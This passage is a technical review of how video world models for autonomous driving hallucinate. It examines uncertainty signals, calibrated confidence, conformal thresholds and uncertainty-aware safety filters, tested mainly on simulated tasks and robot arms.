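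Averaging over the clip can hide a small hazard. Suppose a half-hidden car pulls out in only some samples, which affects 1% of the latent values and raises their variance by 1. The average variance then rises by 0.01, and a reward of 0.892 falls to 0.883. This drop is smaller than the average difference in reward between a correct and a random command.

The reward may also favour slow driving simply because less of the image changes when the ego vehicle brakes, which leaves the samples less room to differ. Vista's formula does not correct for this, and Hansen and Wang found that such a correction makes a large difference.

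### Failures at three stages

Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. They did not test it on road traffic. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, 10 of which they excluded from the initial training. The dataset records every action and comes with working simulators, so they could measure the model's errors and collect more data where it failed.

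Three failure modes differ in the stage at which each begins. In a perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer changes the scene before the model predicts anything. When one model received an unfamiliar maze, for example, the reconstruction could show the player and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. The model then predicted movement through the wrong maze. A driving model's tokenizer makes the same kind of error if it turns a headlight behind a van into the edge of the van.

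In an action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. The model generates an average over the actions that usually occur in such a situation:

$$p(z_{t+1}\mid h,a)\approx\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid h)\,p(z_{t+1}\mid h,a')$$

If a model ignored the actions and predicted the next latent state $z_{t+1}$ from the history $h$ alone, its videos for "hold speed" and "brake" would look almost the same, so comparing them would be pointless. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among samples. If the error with the wrong actions is less than 1.1 times the error with the right ones, they count the actions as ignored.

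A scene-diverging hallucination develops over several steps and shows something physically impossible, such as the ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point. In their measurements, Hansen and Wang use a broader criterion and count a rollout as divergent if repeating the last real frame would match the real frames at least as well.

### Three signals and a correction for motion

Each of Hansen and Wang's three warning signals targets one part of this process, and none requires labels or extra training. The first is the tokenizer's round-trip residual. The system decodes the predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the difference:

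$$u_r=\lVert\hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\rVert$$

A melted car or a garbled maze doesn't resemble anything the tokenizer has learned, so re-encoding it gives a different latent state and a large residual.

The second signal, flow instability, uses the steps by which the model removes noise from a frame. At each step $k$ of $K$, the network computes an estimate $\hat x^{(k)}$ of the finished frame. The signal is the average change between successive estimates in the second half of the process:

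$$u_f=\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K}\lVert\hat x^{(k)}-\hat x^{(k-1)}\rVert$$

The estimate settles early when the history and action largely determine the next frame, and keeps changing until the end when they only weakly constrain it.

The third is the variance between seeds, meaning between predictions that start from different random noise. With $N$ predictions and their average $\bar z$, it is

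$$u_s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert\hat z^{(n)}-\bar z\rVert^2$$

This is close to Vista's measure, although Hansen and Wang compute it for the next latent state instead of a whole clip.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the model predicts the movement well. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by $m$, the typical change in the latent state from one time step to the next:

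$$u^{\text{norm}}=\frac{u}{m}$$

A signal of 0.6 becomes 1.2 in a quiet scene with $m=0.5$ and 0.4 in a busy one with $m=1.5$. The main analysis uses an average for each task as $m$, while data collection uses a running estimate.

The correction could cause problems in a car, because at 50 km/h trees, kerbs and parked vehicles sweep across the whole image and make $m$ large. Dividing by $m$ would then shrink the signal from a half-hidden car whose own movement the model cannot predict. A driving system would probably have to subtract the ego vehicle's motion first or correct each region of the image separately.

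### What the correlation of 0.80 measures

Hansen and Wang tested the three corrected signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. They measured rollout quality as the improvement in image similarity, in decibels, over repeating the last real frame. Each signal's rank correlation with quality had a magnitude of about 0.80, and sequences with higher signals tended strongly to have worse predictions.

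They also tested how well each signal separates failing tasks from sound ones. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen failing task ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
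| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone identifies divergent rollouts almost as well as the three signals, and slightly better than the round-trip residual. The definition of divergence may explain this, because the last real frame of a slow scene stays nearly correct for a long time and a rollout can hardly beat it. Dividing by a small $m$ also raises the corrected signals in slow scenes. The signals and the measured failures may therefore agree partly because both depend on motion. The signals have a clearer advantage over motion in identifying ignored actions.

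The scores in the table also concern whole tasks. A signal can correctly rank a maze game as harder to predict than a swinging pole without flagging the moment when the player passes through a wall. The 9,000 sequences come from 200 tasks, so differences between tasks may account for part of that correlation too. A vehicle mostly has one task, driving, and needs a warning for the second when a car disappears. The signals' usefulness on the road therefore depends on their correlation with error within a task, which could be considerably lower.

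### Filling gaps in the training data

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and they tested this by changing the data but not the architecture. In their training set, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. They continued training the model while sampling each task equally often, rather than each frame, and called this coverage-aware training.

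Training the dynamics model further with equal sampling improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on average and lowered all three signals. Longer training alone did not account for the improvement. The same number of additional steps with ordinary sampling raised the model's sensitivity to actions by only 0.02, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 with equal sampling. But rebalancing, which the developers of GAIA-1 and Drive-WM also used, cannot add situations missing from the recorded data.

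For gaps that resampling cannot fill, Hansen and Wang used the signals to decide which data to collect. In a method they call curiosity, the system rolled out candidate action sequences in the world model, selected the one with the highest round-trip residual, and executed it in the simulator. They collected 50 trajectories for each of 20 tasks, including the 10 that the model had never seen, and compared curiosity with other ways of choosing actions. The table shows results on the unseen tasks after training on the new data.

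| Source of the 50 trajectories | Rollout quality against a repeated frame | Task score when planning |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert program | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven data collection achieved about 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data, and it didn't need anyone who could already do the task. Most of the initial problems were perceptual. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics model on random actions and left the tokenizer unchanged, rollouts remained 11.3 decibels worse than a repeated frame.

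The task scores are less clear-cut. Without new data, the model's rollouts were very poor, yet it scored higher in planning than after training on random actions. The planner starts its search from an imitation policy's suggestions, which may have helped more than the model's predictions did. Each score also comes from only three episodes per task, or 30 in total, so the difference between 0.276 and 0.325 could partly be chance.

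A carmaker could not use the same procedure on public roads, because it would steer the vehicle toward the situations its model predicts least accurately. The carmaker could use it in a simulator, or calculate the signals on existing recordings and train on the drives with the highest values.

### Coverage and the rival explanations

The experiments with new data are the best evidence for the coverage claim, because errors fell while the architecture stayed the same. The clearest example is the tokenizer, whose reconstructions scored 17.3 decibels on unseen tasks and 38.3 on familiar ones. After it was trained on the unseen tasks, its reconstructions of them scored 38.0. Hansen and Wang also mapped four tasks and found the largest round-trip residuals at the edges of the areas covered by the training data.

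Direct measures of coverage give weaker evidence. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted whether the model would fail on it, and distance to the nearest training examples predicted failure less well than the warning signals did. These measures may be crude, since a thousand nearly identical frames add little coverage, but their weak results also leave open the possibility of other causes. Hansen and Wang tried two changes to the training objective. Also training the model to predict rewards made no significant difference, and reweighting the loss worked less well than changing the sampling. They did not compare different architectures on the same data.

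Architecture clearly has some effect on hallucination, and training data can contribute to the same errors. In a side-by-side comparison by Mousakhan and colleagues, the driving model with continuous latent states did better than the one with tokens. Aithal and colleagues found that a diffusion model's impossible samples disappeared when they replaced the learned function with the exact one, and became rarer with more training data.

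The training objective matters too. Gao and colleagues gave Vista an additional loss that puts more weight on regions whose predicted motion differs from the real motion, to counter the weakness of equally weighted losses described for GAIA-1. They trained versions with and without it on the same footage for 10,000 steps each. In one example, the car in front stood still without the additional loss and drove on normally with it. The evidence consists of examples rather than a count, but the difference between the versions cannot come from their training data.

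A model may also receive too little information about the current scene. Gao and colleagues gave the same trained model one, two or three past frames and used a separate network to estimate the ego vehicle's path from each video. The table shows the average distance between the estimated path and the path actually driven.

| Input to Vista | nuScenes, 1 frame | nuScenes, 3 frames | Waymo, 1 frame | Waymo, 3 frames |
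|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 3.79 | 1.82 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Driven path | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Real footage instead of a prediction | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On nuScenes, two more frames roughly halved the error without new training data. On Waymo, they helped much less when the model was also given the path. Part of the benefit may still come from training, because Vista received three frames in 8 of 15 training examples and one frame in only 2 of 15. The error also measures only the ego vehicle's motion, so it doesn't show whether other cars moved correctly.

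Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or to real robot data with sensor noise and hidden parts of the scene. In driving, the results from accident videos and from ReSim's simulated mistakes support the view that poor coverage is a major cause, but they don't establish that it is the main one.

### Confidence for each region of the image

Vista's reward reduces a whole video to one number, which can hide a problem in a small area. C3, a method from Princeton University, trains a video model to estimate its confidence for every small region of every frame. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests C3 on robot arms, not vehicles.

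C3 adds a second, smaller network that reads the video model's internal features. For each value in the latent video, it estimates the probability $\hat q$ that the generated value $\hat x$ lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, $x^*$. During training, the real video is available, so the correct answer is known:

$$y=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|\hat x-x^*|\le\varepsilon\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{BS}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q-y)^2\big]$$

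The loss on the right is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the network minimizes its expected loss by outputting the true probability. If a region is accurate 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.16, while overconfidence at 1.0 gives 0.20 and underconfidence at 0.5 gives 0.25.

To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues grouped the predictions by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the average gap was 7.3 percentage points and the largest was 17.4. They then set up a robot arm in a toy kitchen and changed the background, lighting, clutter, target object or look of the gripper. Across 50 such trajectories, the average gap was 10.0 points and the largest was 17.1.

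These are good results for unfamiliar conditions, though the mathematical guarantee applies only to data like the training data. In the examples, the confidence maps marked a carrot that appeared from nowhere, objects that changed shape in the gripper, and the area hidden behind the robot's arm. A similar map could mark the entrance to a side street behind a van. But Mei and colleagues do not report what share of hallucinated objects C3 caught or how often it marked regions that were correct.

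Good calibration alone does not make a useful alarm. If 95% of all regions are accurate, a network that states 0.95 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, yet it cannot distinguish a false carrot from the kitchen wall. The correlation between confidence and error measures whether it can, and here C3 did less well. Depending on the version and dataset, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.37, where −1 would be ideal. In a direct comparison, variance between repeated generations did slightly better, at 0.42 against −0.36 for C3, but required generating the video several times. (Variance should rise with error and confidence should fall, hence the different signs.)

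C3 could indicate uncertainty about the future in a single video. If the generated side street is empty but a car pulls out in one of five similar situations, the ideal confidence for that region is about 0.8. A planner would then have a reason to leave room, although the confidence map would not show what else might happen there. This only works if the internal features contain some trace of the waiting car. If the tokenizer has erased it, the confidence network receives the features of an ordinary empty street and may output 0.99.

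An earlier method from the same group, S-QUBED, tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in models that turn text into video. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, first let a language model write several detailed versions $Z$ of a prompt $\ell$, then generate several videos $V$ from each. They split the total uncertainty, measured as entropy $h$, into two parts:

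$$h(V\mid\ell)=h(V\mid Z)+h(Z\mid\ell)$$

S-QUBED counts the spread among the detailed prompts as aleatoric and the spread among videos of the same detailed prompt as epistemic. (Strictly, the sum is the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt, which equals the left-hand side only if each video reveals which detailed prompt produced it.) The split does not carry over easily to driving, because even a complete description of the street leaves the waiting driver free to go or stay, and S-QUBED would count the resulting spread as a lack of knowledge.

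### Open futures and shared errors

Suppose a perfect world model generates five videos for holding speed, and the waiting car pulls out one time in five. All five videos agree with a probability of

$$0.8^5+0.2^5\approx0.33$$

In the other 67% of cases, the videos differ, so an alarm triggered by disagreement goes off even though the model has made no mistake. More training data would not stop these false alarms.

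A worse model can look more reliable. If an event occurs in a share $p$ of the samples and changes a latent value by $d$, the variance of that value is $p(1-p)d^2$. This is $0.16d^2$ for the perfect model and about $0.02d^2$ for a model that shows the car pulling out in only one sample in fifty. Because the second model underestimates the danger, it has an eighth of the variance and gets a higher Vista reward.

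Hansen and Wang describe the variance between seeds as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. That is reasonable in a simulated task where the present state and the action largely determine what comes next. In traffic, the same number mixes the model's ignorance with the other driver's freedom. Training several models separately would help to distinguish them. For models indexed by $k$, the total variance splits into

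$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid k)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid k]\big)$$

The first term is the average spread within each model, and the second is the spread between the models' averages. At the side street, well-trained models would each show the car pulling out in about a fifth of their samples, so the first term would be large and the second small. But training five models would take five times as much compute as training one, and Vista's first training phase alone used 128 data-centre processors for about eight days.

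In the opposite failure, the samples agree on the same wrong state and the model gives no warning. Suppose the tokenizer loses the headlight behind the van and all five videos show the same empty street. The variance across them is close to zero, and Vista's reward is close to 1. The predicted street decodes into an ordinary image and encodes back into nearly the same latent state, so the round-trip residual is also low. Flow instability stays low because an empty street is easy to predict. Separately trained models could also share the error if they use the same tokenizer or learned from the same recordings.

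In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such encounters, the tokenizer loses the car in 30 and the model is perfect in the other 970. An alarm for any disagreement among five videos would sound about 650 times, but never for one of the 30 errors. A high alarm rate therefore doesn't prove that the alarm catches hallucinations.

The dynamics model can also cause sampled futures to agree on a wrong or unlikely outcome. Gao and colleagues show a video in which the ego vehicle forces its way across a junction and a passing car stops to avoid a collision. If every sample shows the other driver giving way, the reward for this manoeuvre will be high. In the DriveOddsBench test, the real outcome fell outside all of Vista's sampled futures in about half of the cases, so their spread was a poor guide to the possible error. In a simple example from general video in the S-QUBED paper, a model asked for a man named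 Jeff Einstein showed Albert Einstein. If it did so every time, the videos would agree on the wrong person.

A vehicle does have one way to detect the lost headlight. Before predicting anything, the system can encode the current camera image, decode it, and compare the result with the real image. A difference beside the van would show that the tokenizer had dropped something there. The system would have to look for small local differences, since strong compression changes the whole image slightly. This comparison could not detect a car that the dynamics model removes later. For any of these scores, developers would also have to set the level at which the vehicle responds, which is the purpose of conformal thresholds.

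### The cost of extra samples

Vista's reward takes less computation than generating five complete videos because the samples don't have to look good. Gao and colleagues use 10 denoising steps per sample, compared with 50 for a finished video, so five samples take 50 steps in total. Five steps per sample also gave usable rewards. When they doubled the computation, adding steps separated good paths from bad ones more clearly than adding samples did.

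Vista is currently far too slow to run even 50 steps in a moving vehicle. In the simulator test at Purdue, it took 47 seconds to make a direct prediction on a data-centre processor. If that run used the default 50 steps, computing the reward for one manoeuvre would also take up to 47 seconds. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 650 metres in that time. Scoring three manoeuvres within half a second would require a system about 280 times as fast. With 15 processors, one for each sample, each processor would still have to be about 19 times as fast. Gao and colleagues themselves warn that Vista's random outcomes and delays could make it unsafe to use directly in a vehicle.

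Hansen and Wang's model removes the noise from each new frame in 8 steps. A three-second rollout at 15 frames a second therefore takes 45 × 8 = 360 passes through the dynamics network. Three manoeuvres with five seeds each would take

$$3\times5\times360=5{,}400$$

passes. The seeds can run in parallel, but the frames of one rollout have to follow one another. Flow instability needs no extra passes, because it uses estimates that the model computes anyway, and it identified failing tasks about as well as the variance between seeds. The round-trip residual adds one decoding and one encoding per frame. C3 needs one run of its confidence network alongside a single video. S-QUBED's tests used 10 detailed prompts and 10 videos for each, or 100 videos per request, which at Vista's speed would take well over an hour.

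Planners need even more samples to catch rare events. To have a 95% chance of seeing the car pull out at least once, a planner needs 14 independent samples if the model generates this one time in five, and 149 if it does so one time in fifty. If the tokenizer has lost the car, none of the samples will show it, however many the planner draws.

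## Conformal thresholds and safety filters: limiting what an error can do

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases with known outcomes to set the threshold at which a vehicle responds to a warning signal, without requiring an accurate world model. A safety filter responds by replacing the planner's proposed action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combined the two for robots that rely on a world model. Other researchers have since tested conformal thresholds on simulated and recorded driving, though not on generated video.

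### Why worst-case bounds say little

Two distributions are within ε of each other in total variation if they never disagree by more than ε about the probability of any event. Suppose a world model's prediction for the next step is always this close to the truth, whatever has happened so far. Imagine generating the model's future and the real one side by side, with shared randomness wherever possible. At each step, the two futures stay identical with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the error in the predicted collision probability is therefore limited to

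$$\left|P_{\text{model}}(\text{collision})-P_{\text{true}}(\text{collision})\right|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\le H\varepsilon$$

For ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the model predicts a 1% risk for holding speed, the true risk could be anything up to 21%.

Errors close to this limit can occur. If a car has a 1% chance at each step of pulling out and causing a collision, and the model never shows this, the true risk over 20 steps is 18% but the predicted risk is zero. To guarantee an error below 0.1 percentage points over the same 20 steps, developers would need an ε of 0.00005. They also cannot measure ε for video, because each recorded history has only one real continuation.

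### How split conformal prediction sets a threshold

Split conformal prediction needs no value for ε. Developers keep $n$ recorded cases out of training, run the finished model on them, and give each a score $R_i$ that is higher when the prediction is worse. The score can be the distance between another car's predicted and recorded paths, or one of the model's warning signals.

The method assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks. For an error rate α, developers use the $k$-th smallest calibration score as the threshold:

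$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad \hat q=R_{(k)},\qquad P(R_{n+1}\le\hat q)\ge\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 199 calibration rollouts and an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new score exceeds it only if it ranks among the highest 10 of 200, which happens at most 5% of the time. This bound holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces high scores, so the threshold may be too high to be useful.

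The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration rollouts. For any one set of 199, the true rate typically lies between about 3.5% and 6.5%. With fewer than 19 rollouts, the method gives no finite threshold at 5%.

### An average over comparable cases

If one calibration case in ten involves a half-hidden road user, the exceedance rate could be 50% in those cases and 0% in the rest, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar imbalance in CARLA. They calibrated two vision-language models to recognise planned paths that would lead to a collision. With a single threshold for safe and unsafe paths and a target error rate of 10%, the models missed 29% and 33% of the unsafe paths.

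Even an average error rate of 5% allows many exceedances. A vehicle that makes two decisions a second makes 7,200 an hour, so it would average 360 exceedances an hour. Most would be harmless, because a high score doesn't necessarily mean a collision will follow, and many would occur in clusters as the vehicle passes along the same street. Limiting the average to one an hour would require an error rate of 1 in 7,200 and at least 7,199 calibration cases.

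The guarantee also weakens when a planner searches for unusual manoeuvres. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, note that their guarantee doesn't cover all candidate paths at once. If a planner compares 64 paths, and each has an independent 5% chance of an error above the threshold, at least one path will have such an error in 96% of decisions. The planner is likely to prefer such a path if the error makes it look safer than it is.

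A change in driving style can also invalidate the calibration. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not cross if the car accelerated. Recordings made with the slow car are then not comparable to drives in which it accelerates. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same problem when a planner starts to use conformal predictions, because the vehicle drives differently and other road users respond.

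Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by enlarging the safety distance around the pedestrian's predicted path. If $q$ is the distance calibrated under the old policy $\pi$, the distance for a new policy $\pi'$ is

$$q+\beta\,\lVert\pi'-\pi\rVert$$

Here β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. If a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration could shift the path by at most half a metre (an invented figure), a policy that differs by 2 m/s² would need an extra metre of safety margin. The researchers tested the idea in simulation, where they could calculate β. On a real street, developers would have to know how strongly people react to the car, which the world model was supposed to predict.

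Other corrections address changes in the surroundings. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe a quantity such as traffic density, generate artificial calibration data to match it, and add a margin for the difference between artificial and real behaviour. Their guarantee holds only if that difference is no larger than they assumed. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether new data still resembles the calibration data. If it doesn't, the system adjusts its threshold as errors occur, which controls the average error rate over time. A vehicle could meet this average over a whole drive and still make several errors at one junction.

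### Treating uncertain imagined states as failures

Seo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contains no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into it, the car in the prediction jumps to a safe position elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive into the rectangle.

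Their system, UNISafe, counts an imagined state as a failure if the model is too uncertain about how it would get there. To measure the uncertainty, Seo and colleagues trained five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network $\hat f_k$ outputs a distribution, and the uncertainty is

$$u=\mathcal H\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal H(\hat f_k)$$

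where $\mathcal H$ is a form of entropy. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero. It rises when the networks disagree, so it measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. Training these networks is much cheaper than training several complete world models, and computing both a latent state and its uncertainty takes less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

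A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a known failure. UNISafe combines the margin with the uncertainty:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

Here ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ exceeds ε.

The filter must act before such a state becomes unavoidable. It therefore uses a safety value that, apart from a discount factor, follows the rule

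$$V(\tilde z)=\min\left\{\tilde\ell(\tilde z),\ \max_a V(\tilde z')\right\}$$

Here $\tilde z$ contains the latent state and its uncertainty, and $\tilde z'$ is what the model predicts after action $a$. The value is the worst margin the system would encounter if it acted as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means even the safest actions lead to a known failure or to a state outside what the model has learned. Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn both this value and a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.

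### Setting the threshold and overriding an action

Steps within one trajectory depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues calibrated on whole trajectories. For each held-out trajectory, they found the uncertainty level that 95% of its steps stayed below, then applied the conformal rule to these levels. They used 500 trajectories for the simulated car and 100 for a simulated robot arm, with an error rate of 5% for each. For a real robot arm, they had only 30 trajectories. They used the level that 90% of each trajectory's steps stayed below and an error rate of 10%, so the threshold was the 28th smallest of the 30 levels.

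For the simulated tasks, the guarantee is that at least 95% of trajectories like those in the training data will have no more than 5% of their steps flagged. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because the calibration data contains no such steps.

The filter checks the action the planner proposes. If the uncertainty is below the threshold and the next state's safety value is high enough, the system carries out the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the system halts so that a person can intervene.

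*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) instead sets a conformal threshold on the highest failure probability predicted during a rollout. When the paper's robot is likely to spill a bottle, it switches to a fallback controller. If the hazard disappears from the rollout, the predicted probability can stay low and the rollout may pass this check.

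### Results with a toy car and robot arms

The simulated car test is the only one in the study that resembles driving. The car moves at a constant one metre per second, can turn left or right or go straight, and meets no traffic. It cannot brake, so the test does not cover the choice between holding speed and braking.

For the main comparison, the world model was trained on 1,000 expert drives that avoided a circular obstacle and 50 drives with random actions. A filter that considered only known failures classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions facing the obstacle, the car stayed safe in 82% of runs with UNISafe and 63% with the other filter. Across all roughly 10,000 starting positions, the rates were 97% with UNISafe and 98% with the other filter, so UNISafe improved safety only from the difficult positions.

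When Seo and colleagues increased the random drives from 50 to 500, the filters with and without the uncertainty check both classified states with 97% accuracy. The check made no difference once the data covered the unsafe states. The threshold mattered a lot where coverage was poor. In a test where the data contained no failures, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states judged safe from 5% to 56%.

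In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with simple variance between networks | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

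Simple variance, which does not separate out aleatoric uncertainty, led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. With a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a tower of blocks. The tower still fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures.

UNISafe still failed in a fifth of the simulated attempts, and Seo and colleagues make no guarantee for the whole system. They warn that the world model can still mispredict a familiar transition. For example, if the encoder has already left out the half-hidden car, all the small networks receive the same encoding of an empty street, and their outputs may agree that holding speed is safe.

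Even if the encoder's output includes the car, the filter may not account for the risk that the driver pulls out. That risk is aleatoric uncertainty, which UNISafe deliberately excludes. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is therefore based on the expected outcome rather than the worst one. A road vehicle would need a separate rule that allows for the driver either pulling out or staying put.

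### Penalties can be outweighed by reward

An older approach makes uncertain actions less attractive without forbidding them. MOPO, a method from 2020 for learning a policy from recorded data, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(z,a)=r(z,a)-\lambda u(z,a)$$

In their survey, Wang and colleagues list MOPO as a representative defence against errors in a model's predicted dynamics. MOPO uses a penalty, scaled by the number λ, to discourage a policy from exploiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. A high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

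Suppose holding speed has a reward of 0.81 because a car has disappeared from the predicted video, and braking has a reward of 0.54. With an uncertainty penalty weighted by λ = 0.5, the planner chooses braking only if holding speed is more uncertain than braking by more than 0.54. A threshold instead rejects any action that is too uncertain, whatever its reward.

Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the block task. They used LOMPO, a version of this method for image-based control, and report only one penalty strength, λ = 0.5. The penalised policy failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to the same policy lowered these failure rates to 26% and 36%, but left 33% and 23% of attempts unfinished. When they trained the policy without a penalty, it did nothing useful.

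### Certifying the path a planner has chosen

Developers can deal with the planner's selection by calibrating after it. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, did this with recorded driving from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They used a conventional predictor of vehicle movements, not a world model that generates video. For each case, a fixed procedure chose one of 15 paths for the next four seconds, and the score was

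$$s=\hat m-m^\star$$

Here $\hat m$ is the predicted clearance of the chosen path and $m^\star$ is a conservative measure of its clearance from the road users in the recording. If the procedure tends to choose paths with overestimated clearance, the scores and the threshold $\hat q$ both rise. The certified clearance is $\hat m-\hat q$.

Chang and Ahmed calibrated on 150 drives and tested on another 150. They compared a single predicted future with an average over the worst 10% of sampled futures.

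| Clearance calculated from | Error rate allowed | Distance subtracted | Paths certified as free of contact | Drives within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 10% | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| Worst 10% of samples | 10% | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| One predicted future | 5% | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Worst 10% of samples | 5% | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

With one predicted future, a path with a predicted clearance of two metres is certified for 0.57 metres at a 10% error rate and can't be certified at 5%. Considering the worst samples made the predicted clearance more cautious, so the method had to subtract much less from it.

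The realised clearance includes road users that the predictor left out, so omissions during calibration also raise the threshold. But Chang and Ahmed kept only cases in which the system had detected at least one moving road user nearby, so a street where the only other car was hidden and undetected would not be in the data. The recorded road users also didn't respond to the new path. When they calibrated each city separately for one predicted future, the distance subtracted ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore. The Singapore figure came from a few large errors, but it suggests how wrong one city's threshold could be in another.

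### Checks against current sensor data

A planner can check a path against the obstacles its sensors detect now, rather than those the world model predicts. In simulated parking, JEPA-Shield uses a latent world model to predict the vehicle's motion but takes obstacle positions from the current overhead image. If a predicted state omits a parked car, the car is still in the map used for the check.

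Kim and colleagues calibrated the error in the predicted motion on 1,000 held-out trajectories, with an error rate of 5%. To score a trajectory, they divided each error in position or heading by the largest such error in the training data at the same time step, then took the highest ratio. The resulting threshold gives a range of possible positions around each predicted one, and the whole range must stay clear of obstacles. Every plan must also end in a stop that passes the same check. If the planner's next action fails this check, the vehicle still has the last approved plan. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses a related method, with stricter limits to allow for calibrated model error. Its work includes a robot handling rope.

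In the hardest task, parking a tractor with a trailer, the planner without the safety check succeeded in 60.4% of attempts and had an unsafe event in 34.4%. Adding the check raised the success rate to 72.9%, and also allowing for prediction errors raised it to 82.3%. The complete system had no unsafe events in 288 attempts across three parking tasks, though the true rate could still be about 1%.

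The vehicles moved at no more than 1.5 metres per second, and the check assumes that obstacles stay still. The conformal guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the obstacle map. The network that draws the map shares the world model's encoder, so a car that the encoder loses could be missing from both.

A more independent check on the road would use a different sensor and separate detection software. At the side street, a laser scan might detect the visible part of the bonnet, and the check could then treat a car as present there even if the generated video showed none. Comma.ai's radar-based distance controller was similarly separate from its learned policy.

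Checks based on the present also have limits. Marques and colleagues note that a collision check can fail if the system misses a road user or mispredicts how that road user will react. If no sensor can detect the waiting car, a rule has to account for the possibility that one is there.

### What replanning can and cannot correct

Many planners choose a new path several times a second and carry out only the first part of it. As in the DriveDreamer example of a box in the wrong lane, this replanning soon corrects an error caused by an unlucky random sample, but not one that the model repeats each time.

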